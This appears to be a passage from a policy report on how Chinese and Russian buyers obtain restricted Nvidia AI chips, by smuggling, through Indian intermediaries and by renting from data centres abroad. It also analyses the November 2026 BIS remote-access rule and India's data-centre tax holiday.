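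The match itself looks solid. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best match produced by chance should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). The best matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the researchers reproduced two of the six matches on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative they identified is specially configured AMD hardware, which China can't freely import either. They ruled it out for one model and think it very unlikely for the others.

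The patterns show which kind of chip created a model's initial numbers. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that the same kind of chip did the training. The patterns can't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them in a foreign data centre, lawfully or not.

The size of the training runs doesn't show whether they used diverted chips or chips in foreign data centres. Unemployment Labs estimates that each run took between about 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. The roughly 40,000 B200s in the Super Micro case would have been more than enough for all of them, but so would a single data centre in Malaysia that, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for the Chinese company ByteDance to use.

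Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300, which weakly suggests renting rather than smuggling, because Nvidia sells these chips mainly in large racks that are harder to smuggle than ordinary servers. Not all Chinese developers have moved to Blackwell. The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu still match the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

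Network evidence has a similar limit. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, but Tom's Hardware reported that the finding didn't show where the chips physically were.

### When one route closes

After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to the *Financial Times*. Some Chinese companies that had lost their legal supply presumably bought smuggled chips instead.

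In December 2026 the newspaper reported that smugglers were buying chips in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them to China through Hong Kong. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) reports that the shift began in late 2025 and has sped up in recent months. The November 2026 rule therefore can't have started the shift, but it probably added to it, since *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that the new licence requirements disrupted the old route. European distributors are also easier to approach because their sales to local customers face fewer checks, according to Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown* (2026).

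Officials in Germany and Denmark said they were monitoring trade or compliance, while those in Britain and France declined to comment.

People in the trade told the *Financial Times* that the new route has less capacity and is less reliable than the old one through Southeast Asia. The old route could handle complete training servers, but the new one mostly carries individual chips, which buyers must build into working systems in China. The difference matters most to buyers who want to train large models.

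Sharp price rises in China also suggest that smugglers have not simply replaced one route with another of the same size. TechSpot reported that some high-end chips have doubled in price there in six months. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that is also banned from export to China, went from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months.

But other causes have probably contributed. Demand for computing is growing, and lawful supplies have fallen far short of what Washington allowed. A US congressional committee said that the government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but that most had never shipped. Beijing's import restrictions are one likely reason. If the approved chips were about as powerful as H200s, they would have provided more computing power than all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median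 estimate. According to a data centre executive, Nvidia has also told Chinese customers that it is unlikely to deliver the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell chip that the rules allow it to sell to China.

The people describing the shortage also sell chips, and scarcity helps them justify their prices. Still, the evidence suggests that closing the Southeast Asian route has moved part of the trade elsewhere and suppressed another part, at least for now. Smugglers may expand the European route as they get used to it.

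### Whether any route to China runs through India

C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. This finding comes from an analysis of trade data, not a court ruling that anyone broke the law.

The amounts are small. The average shipment was worth $268,000, not much more than the chips in a single eight-H100 server. At $25,000 per H100, the total for all three countries would buy about 540 chips, so India's share must be smaller. That total is less than 3% of the value of what prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants sent to China in a few weeks. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it could count only chips explicitly named in the records.

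The big prosecutions centre on Southeast Asia, and the December reports of new routes name European countries, not India. The better-documented shipments of servers from India went to Russia. The evidence so far supports only a minor role for India in the China trade, though it shows that smugglers already know the route through India.

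## Nvidia servers sent from India to Russia

Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, exported 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of the servers, and all 998 had Nvidia's H100 chips. This is the one well-documented case of AI hardware passing through India.

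### From Malaysia to Mumbai to Russia

The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, Dell's most advanced model at the time, and cost about $260,000 each. Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered XE9680s from Malaysia, and the Singapore branch of another subsidiary, Dell Global BV, supplied them. India imported 1,407 from Malaysia between March and August 2024. Documents for at least 834 of the servers that went to Russia listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Under the US rules, a server that took this route was re-exported from Malaysia to India, transferred at least once within India, and then re-exported to Russia.

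The buyers were two Russian trading companies, I.S. and Main Chain. Main Chain was founded only in January 2023, and its director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator. Shreya had earlier sold computer equipment to two other Russian traders but stopped two months before the United States sanctioned them.

Shreya's ties to Russia are much older than the war in Ukraine. Sujit Kumar Singh founded the company in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines. Between 2011 and 2013 it borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a state bank that Russia later made the main lender to its defence industry. It still owed the bank most of its debt in 2022–23. The loans show how much the company depended on Russia, though not that the bank had anything to do with the servers. Its medicine sales there came to $22 million between January 2022 and August 2024. The servers sent over five months were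 worth nearly fourteen times as much.

David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, attributed the growth in this kind of trade to "the huge volume of rupees" that Russia had earned by selling oil, rather than to Indian policy. Rupees are hard to convert into other currencies, so Russian companies had a reason to spend them on whatever Indian traders could supply.

### What trade records can show

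Importers and exporters declare each shipment to customs, usually with a product code, a description, a value and the names of both parties. Commercial firms compile these declarations, and Bloomberg used data from two such firms, ImportGenius and NBD. A journalist can search the export records for a model name and then look for the same model in the import records.

The match is stronger if the records identify individual items. The Reporters' Collective's *Indian Traders Saw a War and Cashed In* describes how journalists traced aircraft parts from Western companies through India to Russia by comparing serial numbers, product numbers and bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo. For the servers, Bloomberg published totals rather than a match for each machine. The inference is still good, because few Indian companies were likely to be trading such an expensive model and the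 export papers named Malaysia.

Customs records don't cover sales within India, so they don't show who sold the servers to Shreya, or whether Dell or a distributor knew where the servers would go next. They also don't show where the servers went after reaching the Russian importer. Main Chain and I.S are traders, so the actual users could be banks, universities, cloud companies or weapons laboratories.

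The value is also in dispute. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, said that Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023 "totaling tens of millions of dollars" (OFAC 2024), far below Bloomberg's $300 million. OFAC may have counted only the shipments it could confirm itself. Bloomberg's figure is probably closer to the truth. StateWatch's *The Indian Node* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian think tank, found that India sent Russia $417 million of computer processing units in 2024, most of them from Shreya. But StateWatch, like Bloomberg, used commercial trade data, so the two counts may share errors.

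### About 8,000 H100s

Each XE9680 holds eight processors, so the 998 confirmed servers contained 7,984 H100s. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, their combined TPP was 126 million. If the other 113 servers were equally powerful, the total would be about 140 million.

The number of confirmed chips is just under half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Linked together, they would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, or about a year at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A Russian developer with all of them could have trained a respectable model, but not one that could compete with the strongest, because the largest data centres already had about twelve times as much computing power by September 2024.

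The shipments equaled about 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China in 2024. But in five months, one drug company sent Russia H100s equal to 16% of the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years.

Nobody has shown that the servers ended up in one place. Two traders could easily have sold them to dozens of customers, and a single eight-chip server is enough to run many models or analyse satellite images.

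The Nvidia hardware that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons is different from the servers sent from India. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in December 2026 that Ukrainian intelligence had recovered a Jetson Orin, a small computing module, from a cruise missile, according to Faisal (2026), in *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*. Rack servers are not built into missiles, so we can learn little from such finds about what happened to Shreya's shipments.

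Yle reported that Russian companies had bought a total of $108 million in Nvidia products since February 2022, about a third of the value of Shreya's servers alone. The most likely explanation is that Yle counted goods declared as Nvidia's but missed chips inside servers declared as Dell's. If so, other counts of chip shipments could miss a lot of hardware in the same way.

### Lawful in India, restricted elsewhere

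Bloomberg described Shreya's exports as perfectly legal, and from India's point of view they probably were. StateWatch's *The Indian Knot* (2026) explains that India applies UN Security Council sanctions but not those imposed by individual states. The Security Council has adopted no sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Russia can veto any proposal.

India has its own export control list, called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). An exporter of a listed item needs an authorisation, normally from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade. The list began mainly as a control on goods for weapons of mass destruction. It now also has a category for electronics, computers and other dual-use goods, modelled on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's members, which include both India and Russia, agree on what to control, but each decides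 for itself which exports to allow.

SCOMET is therefore no substitute for an embargo on Russia. It also measures computers differently from the US chip rules, mainly by their speed in calculations with the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation. H100 servers are fast at these calculations too, so they may have needed an Indian authorisation, but officials didn't say whether they did. One official told Bloomberg that India's exports of controlled goods fully complied with its laws and its non-proliferation obligations. In December 2024 a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told Parliament that the Indian firms under US sanctions had not broken Indian law.

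Under American law, the sale from Malaysia to an ordinary Indian buyer needed no licence in 2024. The onward shipment to Russia did need one, even though the seller was Indian, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it. The EU also bans sales of such servers to Russia, but its ban applies to European companies and people, so it did not cover the drug company in Mumbai. Dell Global BV has a Dutch company form, so EU law probably applied to its Singapore branch. Even if it did, a sale to India would normally have been lawful unless the branch had reason to know that the servers were going to Russia.

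Dell said it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022, requires its distributors to follow export controls, and acts against those that don't, up to ending the relationship. Nvidia said it works with partners to ensure that sales comply with the controls and acts on any violations. Neither statement explains how several hundred million dollars' worth of servers got past those checks. Shreya did not reply to Bloomberg or to a later invitation from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (*Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*).

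### Pressure and sanctions

Western governments had been complaining to New Delhi for months. In July 2024 the US Deputy Treasury Secretary, Wally Adeyemo, wrote to the Confederation of Indian Industry to warn that foreign banks doing business with Russia's military industry risked sanctions. American and European officials also visited India, but envoys who raised the matter got little response, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024). People familiar with the Indian government's position said that it had looked into the companies Washington had named, that Shreya was not among them, and that the matter was closed.

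On 30 October 2024, two days after Bloomberg's story, OFAC sanctioned 19 Indian companies, including Shreya, and two Indian nationals, according to Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues (2024) in *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets*. Deccan Herald reported that an American official said the administration had been "very direct and blunt" with India about trends it wanted to stop early.

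A listing freezes any assets a company has in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with it. OFAC doesn't have to prove in court that the company broke a law. Foreign banks that handle its business may also lose access to the American financial system, and that risk can matter more to an Indian exporter than anything in Indian law. OFAC made one large exception for Shreya by still allowing trade in medicines with it.

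European governments moved more slowly. By October 2024, the EU had sanctioned only a few India-based entities. When journalists later identified 12 Indian firms that had supplied Western aircraft parts to Russia, three were under US sanctions and none under European ones. The European Commission said it had found no concrete evidence of evasion by Indian intermediaries in that trade.

The United States left Hayers Infotech, a computer company with the same Mumbai address as Shreya, off its October 2024 list. This was the most important omission for servers. Together, the two firms had exported $434 million of high-tech goods to Russia between February 2022 and Bloomberg's investigation. Britain sanctioned Hayers in September 2025, and Ukraine did the same three months later.

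Around 1 July 2026, Washington removed four Indian companies from its sanctions list without giving reasons, according to The New Indian Express' *US de-lists four Indian companies sanctioned over Russia links* (2026). The four, which did not include Shreya, were RRG Engineering Technologies, Lokesh Machines, Galaxy Bearings and Shaurya Aeronautics, according to Nair's *US Removes Hyderabad, Ahmedabad and Delhi Firms From Russia Sanctions List* (2026).

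### What India still sends

The best recent figures come from StateWatch and cover the Common High Priority List, 50 customs codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up the list. It includes the code for processing units, which covers ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips.

| Year | India's exports of listed goods to Russia | Share of all its exports to Russia |
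|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $58 million | 1.4% |
| 2022 | $136 million | 3.8% |
| 2023 | $266 million | 5.5% |
| 2024 | $606 million | 10.8% |
| 2025 | $249 million | 4.8% |

Another $23.6 million followed in January and February 2026, a little over half of 2025's monthly average.

StateWatch attributes the fall to the US sanctions, noting that exports in autumn 2024 were 7.5 times lower than in the summer. Exports peaked at $129 million in July, so even if every summer month had matched that peak, the autumn total would have been about $52 million. Exports in September and October must therefore have been far below July's, but the US imposed the sanctions only on 30 October. Adeyemo's letter may have frightened exporters and their banks earlier, or the Russian buyers may have already received what they had ordered. The sanctions probably did more to stop the trade from recovering than to cause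 the fall.

Indian practice has changed less than the figures have. The government said it was working to "sensitise" companies to export controls, which is advice rather than a new prohibition. Indian media reported in December 2025 that large companies had become reluctant to deal with Russia and that most of the trade was now handled by small and medium-sized firms, which are harder to deter if they have no American business.

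Servers are also still going to Russia. Shipments of processing units fell from $417 million in 2024 to $78 million in the fourteen months to February 2026, and Hayers supplied 98% of them. StateWatch reports that these included PowerEdge servers, but PowerEdge is Dell's whole server range, and many models have no AI chips. If the full $78 million had been spent on XE9680s at the 2024 price, Russia would have received about 300 of them, containing 2,400 AI chips. The true number is probably much lower, unless exporters who now have a reason to hide such shipments have begun to misdescribe them.

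### One exporter or a national pattern

In October 2024, officials told Bloomberg that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China, and that almost a fifth of the sensitive technology reaching Russia's military industry came through India. That rank depended largely on processing units, which made up almost 70% of the listed goods India sent Russia in 2024. Without them, the total would have been $189 million. Shreya and Hayers may account for about 40% of India's listed exports to Russia over four years, if nearly all their high-tech exports were on the list.

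The wider trade does exist, though. The journalists who traced aircraft parts found more than 700 cargoes, worth over $50 million. At least five of the Indian firms were founded after the sanctions began, and one had previously been an online clothing retailer with no revenue. These cases make it more plausible that other Indian traders would handle AI servers if a buyer asked, but they aren't evidence that any have.

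The evidence on AI hardware is limited to two related companies with unusually close ties to Russia. It shows that thousands of H100s could leave India openly, under their own model name, without Indian authorities stopping them, but it is too limited to estimate how often this happens. It is also a poor guide to how India would treat chips bound for China, because India regards Russia as an old partner and China as a rival, and so has its own reasons to stop a trade that strengthens China.

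## Renting restricted chips from data centres abroad

Until November 2026, renting chips in data centres abroad was a mostly lawful way for Chinese AI developers to use Nvidia's best chips, and it probably gave them about as much computing power as smuggling did. A company that rents chips needs only a contract and a good internet connection, not the freight companies and customs papers needed by the Russian traders who bought Shreya's servers.

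### How a company uses chips it can't buy

A rental can involve four parties. The chip owner buys the servers, and a data-centre operator provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud reseller may rent capacity in bulk and resell it in smaller amounts to the customer, which runs its software on the chips. Amazon and Microsoft often own the chips, run the building and sell access themselves. In Southeast Asia, different companies usually do these jobs. Garcia Herrero found that only 16% of the region's data centres are self-built, compared with 48% of American capacity. The rest are colocation sites, where an operator rents out space for other companies' servers. Under the headquarters test, a Chinese company would need a licence to put its own Nvidia servers in such a site, so it looks for someone else to own them.

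A customer in Beijing or Hangzhou who trains a model this way needs to download only its weights, the numbers set during training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Stored at one byte each, they would take less than forty minutes to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for model weights, but BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

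Data-centre staff told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026). This division suits the hardware the companies can get, since Huawei's processors are less of a handicap for running models than for training them.

### Why the older rules did not clearly apply

Export law restricts who can receive an item, but a customer who uses a chip remotely does not receive it. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore import chips lawfully and rent remote access to them to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

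*Caijing* lists three kinds of conduct that could still break American law: renting by a company on the Entity List or a sanctions list, hiding the real customer behind a shell company or false documents, and moving the chips to China. Everything else was largely a question of policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that BIS could have attached remote-access conditions to its chip licences but had not historically done so. It suggested that Washington might have left the gap open on purpose, because renting let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology and left Washington something to restrict later.

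Moonshot's Kimi K3 model helped to change this. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs later found Blackwell traces in Moonshot's work, which are consistent with his claim about the hardware but can't confirm the country. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas.

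### What Chinese companies rent, and how much

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the most visible customer. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot's account of the move offshore named Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, two of China's best-known model families.

DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters presumes the customer is ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in Johor, where contracted data-centre capacity has grown from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300.

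Two counts suggest that about a third of the data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia depend on China in some way. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity there has Chinese owners or tenants, a share that would rise to 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a *New York Times* finding that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in these countries. Neither figure counts AI chips, because the data centres also hold ordinary servers for shops and video services.

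The number of chips is much less certain, since cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling based on the 16 million H100 equivalents that the main American cloud companies hold, after allowing for what American AI labs rent.

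Combining two sources gives a narrower estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects rented foreign chips to provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including what it rents, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Taking 23% of that total gives about 640,000 rented H100 equivalents, with a range of 410,000 to 1.1 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025 was 660,000.

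Epoch AI's estimates of China's lawful, domestic and smuggled supply add up to about 1.9 million. If ChinaTalk's total is right, that would leave 900,000 for renting, a somewhat higher figure. The dates and methods don't match exactly, so the agreement is only rough. About two-thirds of China's overseas rentals are in Southeast Asia, so most of this business was in countries where the November 2026 rule also requires licences for the chips themselves.

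### Section 744.24, step by step

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, and servers containing them, when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to certain companies. Because the requirement applies to the hardware and not the rental itself, BIS can restrict renting without declaring that cloud computing is an export. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could grant a licence even when the tenant is Chinese.

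The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of sale. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the EAR, so a server maker that sells 2,000 chips to a data centre has to ask who the tenants will be and who owns them.

For rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the headquarters test to the data centre's customer instead of the chips' buyer. The test covers Russian companies as well as Chinese ones, which matters for Indian operators. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies to a Chinese company that rents through a reseller.

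The licence requirement begins when such customers get access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Mumbai and 400 in Chennai, and the two sites are linked in this way, all 800 count towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the equipment that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

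A data centre can also cross the limit after receiving the chips, for example by taking on a large Chinese tenant. The owner or operator then needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. TikTok's system for choosing the next video is an obvious candidate, so ByteDance could keep some of its foreign capacity. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption covers only computing used exclusively for recommendations, and the parties must meet reporting requirements. A cluster that ranks videos and also trains a chatbot would not qualify. An operator would have trouble distinguishing these uses from outside, which is one reason for the interest in technical checks on how customers use chips.

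Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule's wording, applying by then is not enough. Those that continue the service without a licence "face future export restrictions". The penalty is odd because it threatens their supply of new chips but does not describe the continued service as a violation. BIS may have doubted its power to punish a company for using chips it had bought lawfully. The threat is still serious for any data centre that needs to replace its hardware every few years.

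### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is also equivalent to about 330 B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. Four of Nvidia's GB200 racks fall just below the threshold, and a fifth would exceed it. Those four racks draw about half a megawatt, so Garcia Herrero is right that the threshold is low enough to affect almost any AI data centre with a large Chinese customer.

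The table compares the threshold with clusters described earlier. It treats all the Blackwell chips in the second and fourth rows as B200s.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s or 330 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| Chinese models with Blackwell traces (500–3,000 chips each) | 18–108 million | 1.5–9 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B (16,384 H100s) | 260 million | 22 |
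| Malaysian data centre for ByteDance (36,000 Blackwell chips) | 1.3 billion | 110 |
| One-gigawatt campus of GB200 racks | 17 billion | 1,400 |

A developer limited to 760 H100s could not train a model that competes with the strongest. The chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, and more than ten at a realistic 40% of that speed. At first sight, BIS therefore seems to have set the threshold much too low.

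The second row suggests why BIS might want the threshold where it is. Chinese developers have trained strong models with a few hundred to a few thousand Blackwell chips, and a threshold of 16,000 H100s would have missed all of those runs. Customers could still do substantial work below the actual threshold. TPP measures speed, not total computation, so a customer with 330 B200s could do in about three to five months what 500 of them do in two or three. It could also rent from several unconnected operators and run a different experiment at each. Joining those sites for a single large training run would be slow, and might turn them into linked data centres.

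### Three customers of an Indian data centre

Suppose an Indian company operates 2,000 H100s in Mumbai, with a total TPP of about 32 million.

If an American company rents all the chips in an Indian data centre, section 744.24 doesn't require a licence, because the size of the data centre is irrelevant if no customer has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. The Indian operator still has to check whether the American company belongs to a Chinese group, because it would then count as Chinese. The operator also has to check whether the company is a reseller. If it is, its own customers count too, and the operator needs to know who they are.

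Next, a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent asks to rent 1,000 H100s. These total 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so a licence is required. If the operator already has the chips, it must apply for the licence itself. If it is buying them to fill this order and has told the server maker so, the server maker must get the licence before shipping them to India. An order for 700 chips, or about 11 million TPP, would be below the threshold if the operator had no other Chinese customers.

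Finally, a hundred small Chinese companies might each rent one eight-chip server. Together they would have 800 H100s and 12.7 million TPP, just over the limit, though each would have only about 1% of that amount. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether BIS adds up different customers' chips. Its summary of the rule refers to access for "companies", while its fuller description refers to "an entity". The word "aggregate" doesn't show which is meant, because BIS also uses it for adding up the chips in a single server.

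There are good arguments for and against adding the customers together. One developer could otherwise hide behind a hundred front companies, but a hundred unrelated start-ups with eight chips each can't train a large model. A cautious operator would add them up and stop at about 750 H100s until BIS clarifies the point. It would have to include any Russian customers in the total. Below the threshold, section 744.24 would not stop the operator from renting to a Russian company, although doing so could still risk US sanctions.

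### Objections to the rule

Data-centre companies have reason to contest BIS's claims that some past rentals were unlawful. BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that sellers already needed a licence to supply chips "for" companies headquartered in China. Read broadly, that requirement could cover a cluster that a Malaysian company bought to fill a Chinese tenant's order.

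For ordinary rentals, the operators have the better argument. BIS twice told the industry that cloud capacity was outside the EAR, and it probably would not have needed a new control with a 90-day deadline if those rentals had always required licences. The agency's position is stronger where a Chinese customer chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and used every chip, because officials could argue that the customer was the real end user from the start.

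Resellers make it hard for a data centre operator to know who is using its chips. An Indian operator may see only one tenant, such as a cloud company in Dubai, which may have hundreds of customers of its own. The operator can demand their names in the contract, but it can't easily check them, and the reseller has commercial reasons to keep them secret. BIS relies on due diligence and the knowledge standard, which should work against an operator that avoids asking. They are much less effective against a reseller that lies well, since an honest operator that has made proper checks may have no "knowledge" to act on. This gives determined customers a reason to use longer chains of companies, much as chip smugglers do.

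Renting inside the United States is a larger omission. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that BIS has limited tools there, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. Section 744.24 also applies only when there is an export, re-export or transfer abroad, so a Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could try to rent one in Virginia without triggering the section. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not yet passed, would give BIS authority over remote access.

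American suppliers worry about lost business. 황 reported that Nvidia opposed wider controls on foreign data centres. Nvidia's halt on shipments to Southeast Asia is temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). BIS answers that it still supports legitimate use of American technology worldwide, and notes that existing rules already bar the same Chinese companies from buying the chips.

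The data centres and their lenders are more exposed than Nvidia, which has other buyers waiting. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for sites that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, have met delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, although no one has reported a cancellation. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project, who said that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators reserve more electricity than they need in order to fix its price, so some of that capacity may never have been firm.

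Within a week of the rule taking effect, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 had fallen, and Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US", according to the head of the company Liquid Compute, quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If this continues, the rule will move computing power from Chinese to American customers, which is close to what Washington wants. Any new hub that hopes to rent to the same Americans would also face more competition.

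### What could still change

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into force without first asking for comments. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and how BIS adds up access across sites. A clear statement on whether small customers count together would help operators most and would take BIS little effort. Companies could also ask which checks on a reseller are enough, how to prove that a cluster only runs recommendations, and what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending on 17 February.

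The comments are less likely to lead BIS to drop the control altogether, but diplomacy might. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, nine days before the comment period does, and Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks between the two countries. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably end up between trading its controls away and enforcing them strictly. Licences for Chinese tenants would be an easy concession, since BIS already decides them case by case and could approve more without changing the rule.

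## India's plan to sell AI computing to the world

India wants a share of the business that Malaysia and its neighbours have built, but with American companies as the main tenants instead of Chinese ones. On 1 February 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced that foreign cloud companies would pay no Indian tax until 2047 on computing they sell to the world from Indian data centres. Experts cited in *Budget 2026* (Agarwal, 2026) thought the measure could bring in $70–100 billion of investment.

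### How a server can create a tax bill

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there. This usually means an office or a factory, but equipment can be enough. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes two Indian cases that worried cloud companies. In 2007 a tax tribunal in Delhi held that Galileo, a travel reservations company, had a permanent establishment because of the computer terminals it had supplied to Indian travel agents. In 2018 another tax authority took a similar view of Mastercard's processing machines in India, even though an Indian subsidiary owned them. The authority looked mainly at how far Mastercard controlled the machines and used them in its core business.

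A cloud company controls its servers at least as closely. If it sold computing from Mumbai to a customer in Germany, India could claim tax on part of the profit, and the company and the government could argue for years over the size of that part. The company would not face this risk in India if it made the same sale from Singapore.

The tax holiday is therefore less a subsidy than a promise not to make that claim. Two Indian tax lawyers argue in Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026) that investors should value this clarity more than the exemptions. India gives up little revenue on sales that companies would otherwise have made from another country, but more on companies that were already selling abroad from India, such as Amazon, which has run data centres in Mumbai since 2016.

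### What Parliament enacted

Parliament put the exemption into the Finance Act 2026, which became law on 30 March, according to RegFollower. The original wording, reproduced by TaxGuru, exempts income that a foreign company earns "by way of procuring data centre services" from a "specified data centre" in India. It set four main conditions:

- The central government has notified the foreign company, which means naming it officially as eligible.
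- The foreign company does not own or operate any of the data centre's infrastructure or resources.
- It makes all its sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.
- It gives the tax authorities the information they require.

The data centre also needed official notification, and an Indian company had to own and operate it.

An amending act has since removed the notification requirements for both the foreign company and the data centre, with effect from 1 April. Rao's *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026* reports that the act received the President's assent on 17 August 2026. The act also lets the Indian operator lease the data centre instead of owning it. Many descriptions of the tax holiday are now out of date because they still mention "notified" companies and data centres.

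The tax authorities explain in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that the duty to supply information is enough. Nasscom, the main association of Indian technology companies, had lobbied for this kind of approach. The group did not want the scheme to become "a route to impose wider investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions", according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

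The change makes sense as tax policy, but it also removed a step in which Indian officials would have reviewed each foreign company and data centre before business began. The remaining conditions distinguish customers only by whether they are in India. The exemption does not exclude foreign companies with Chinese parents, although American law would limit the chips they could use. The government can still add conditions for data centres by rule.

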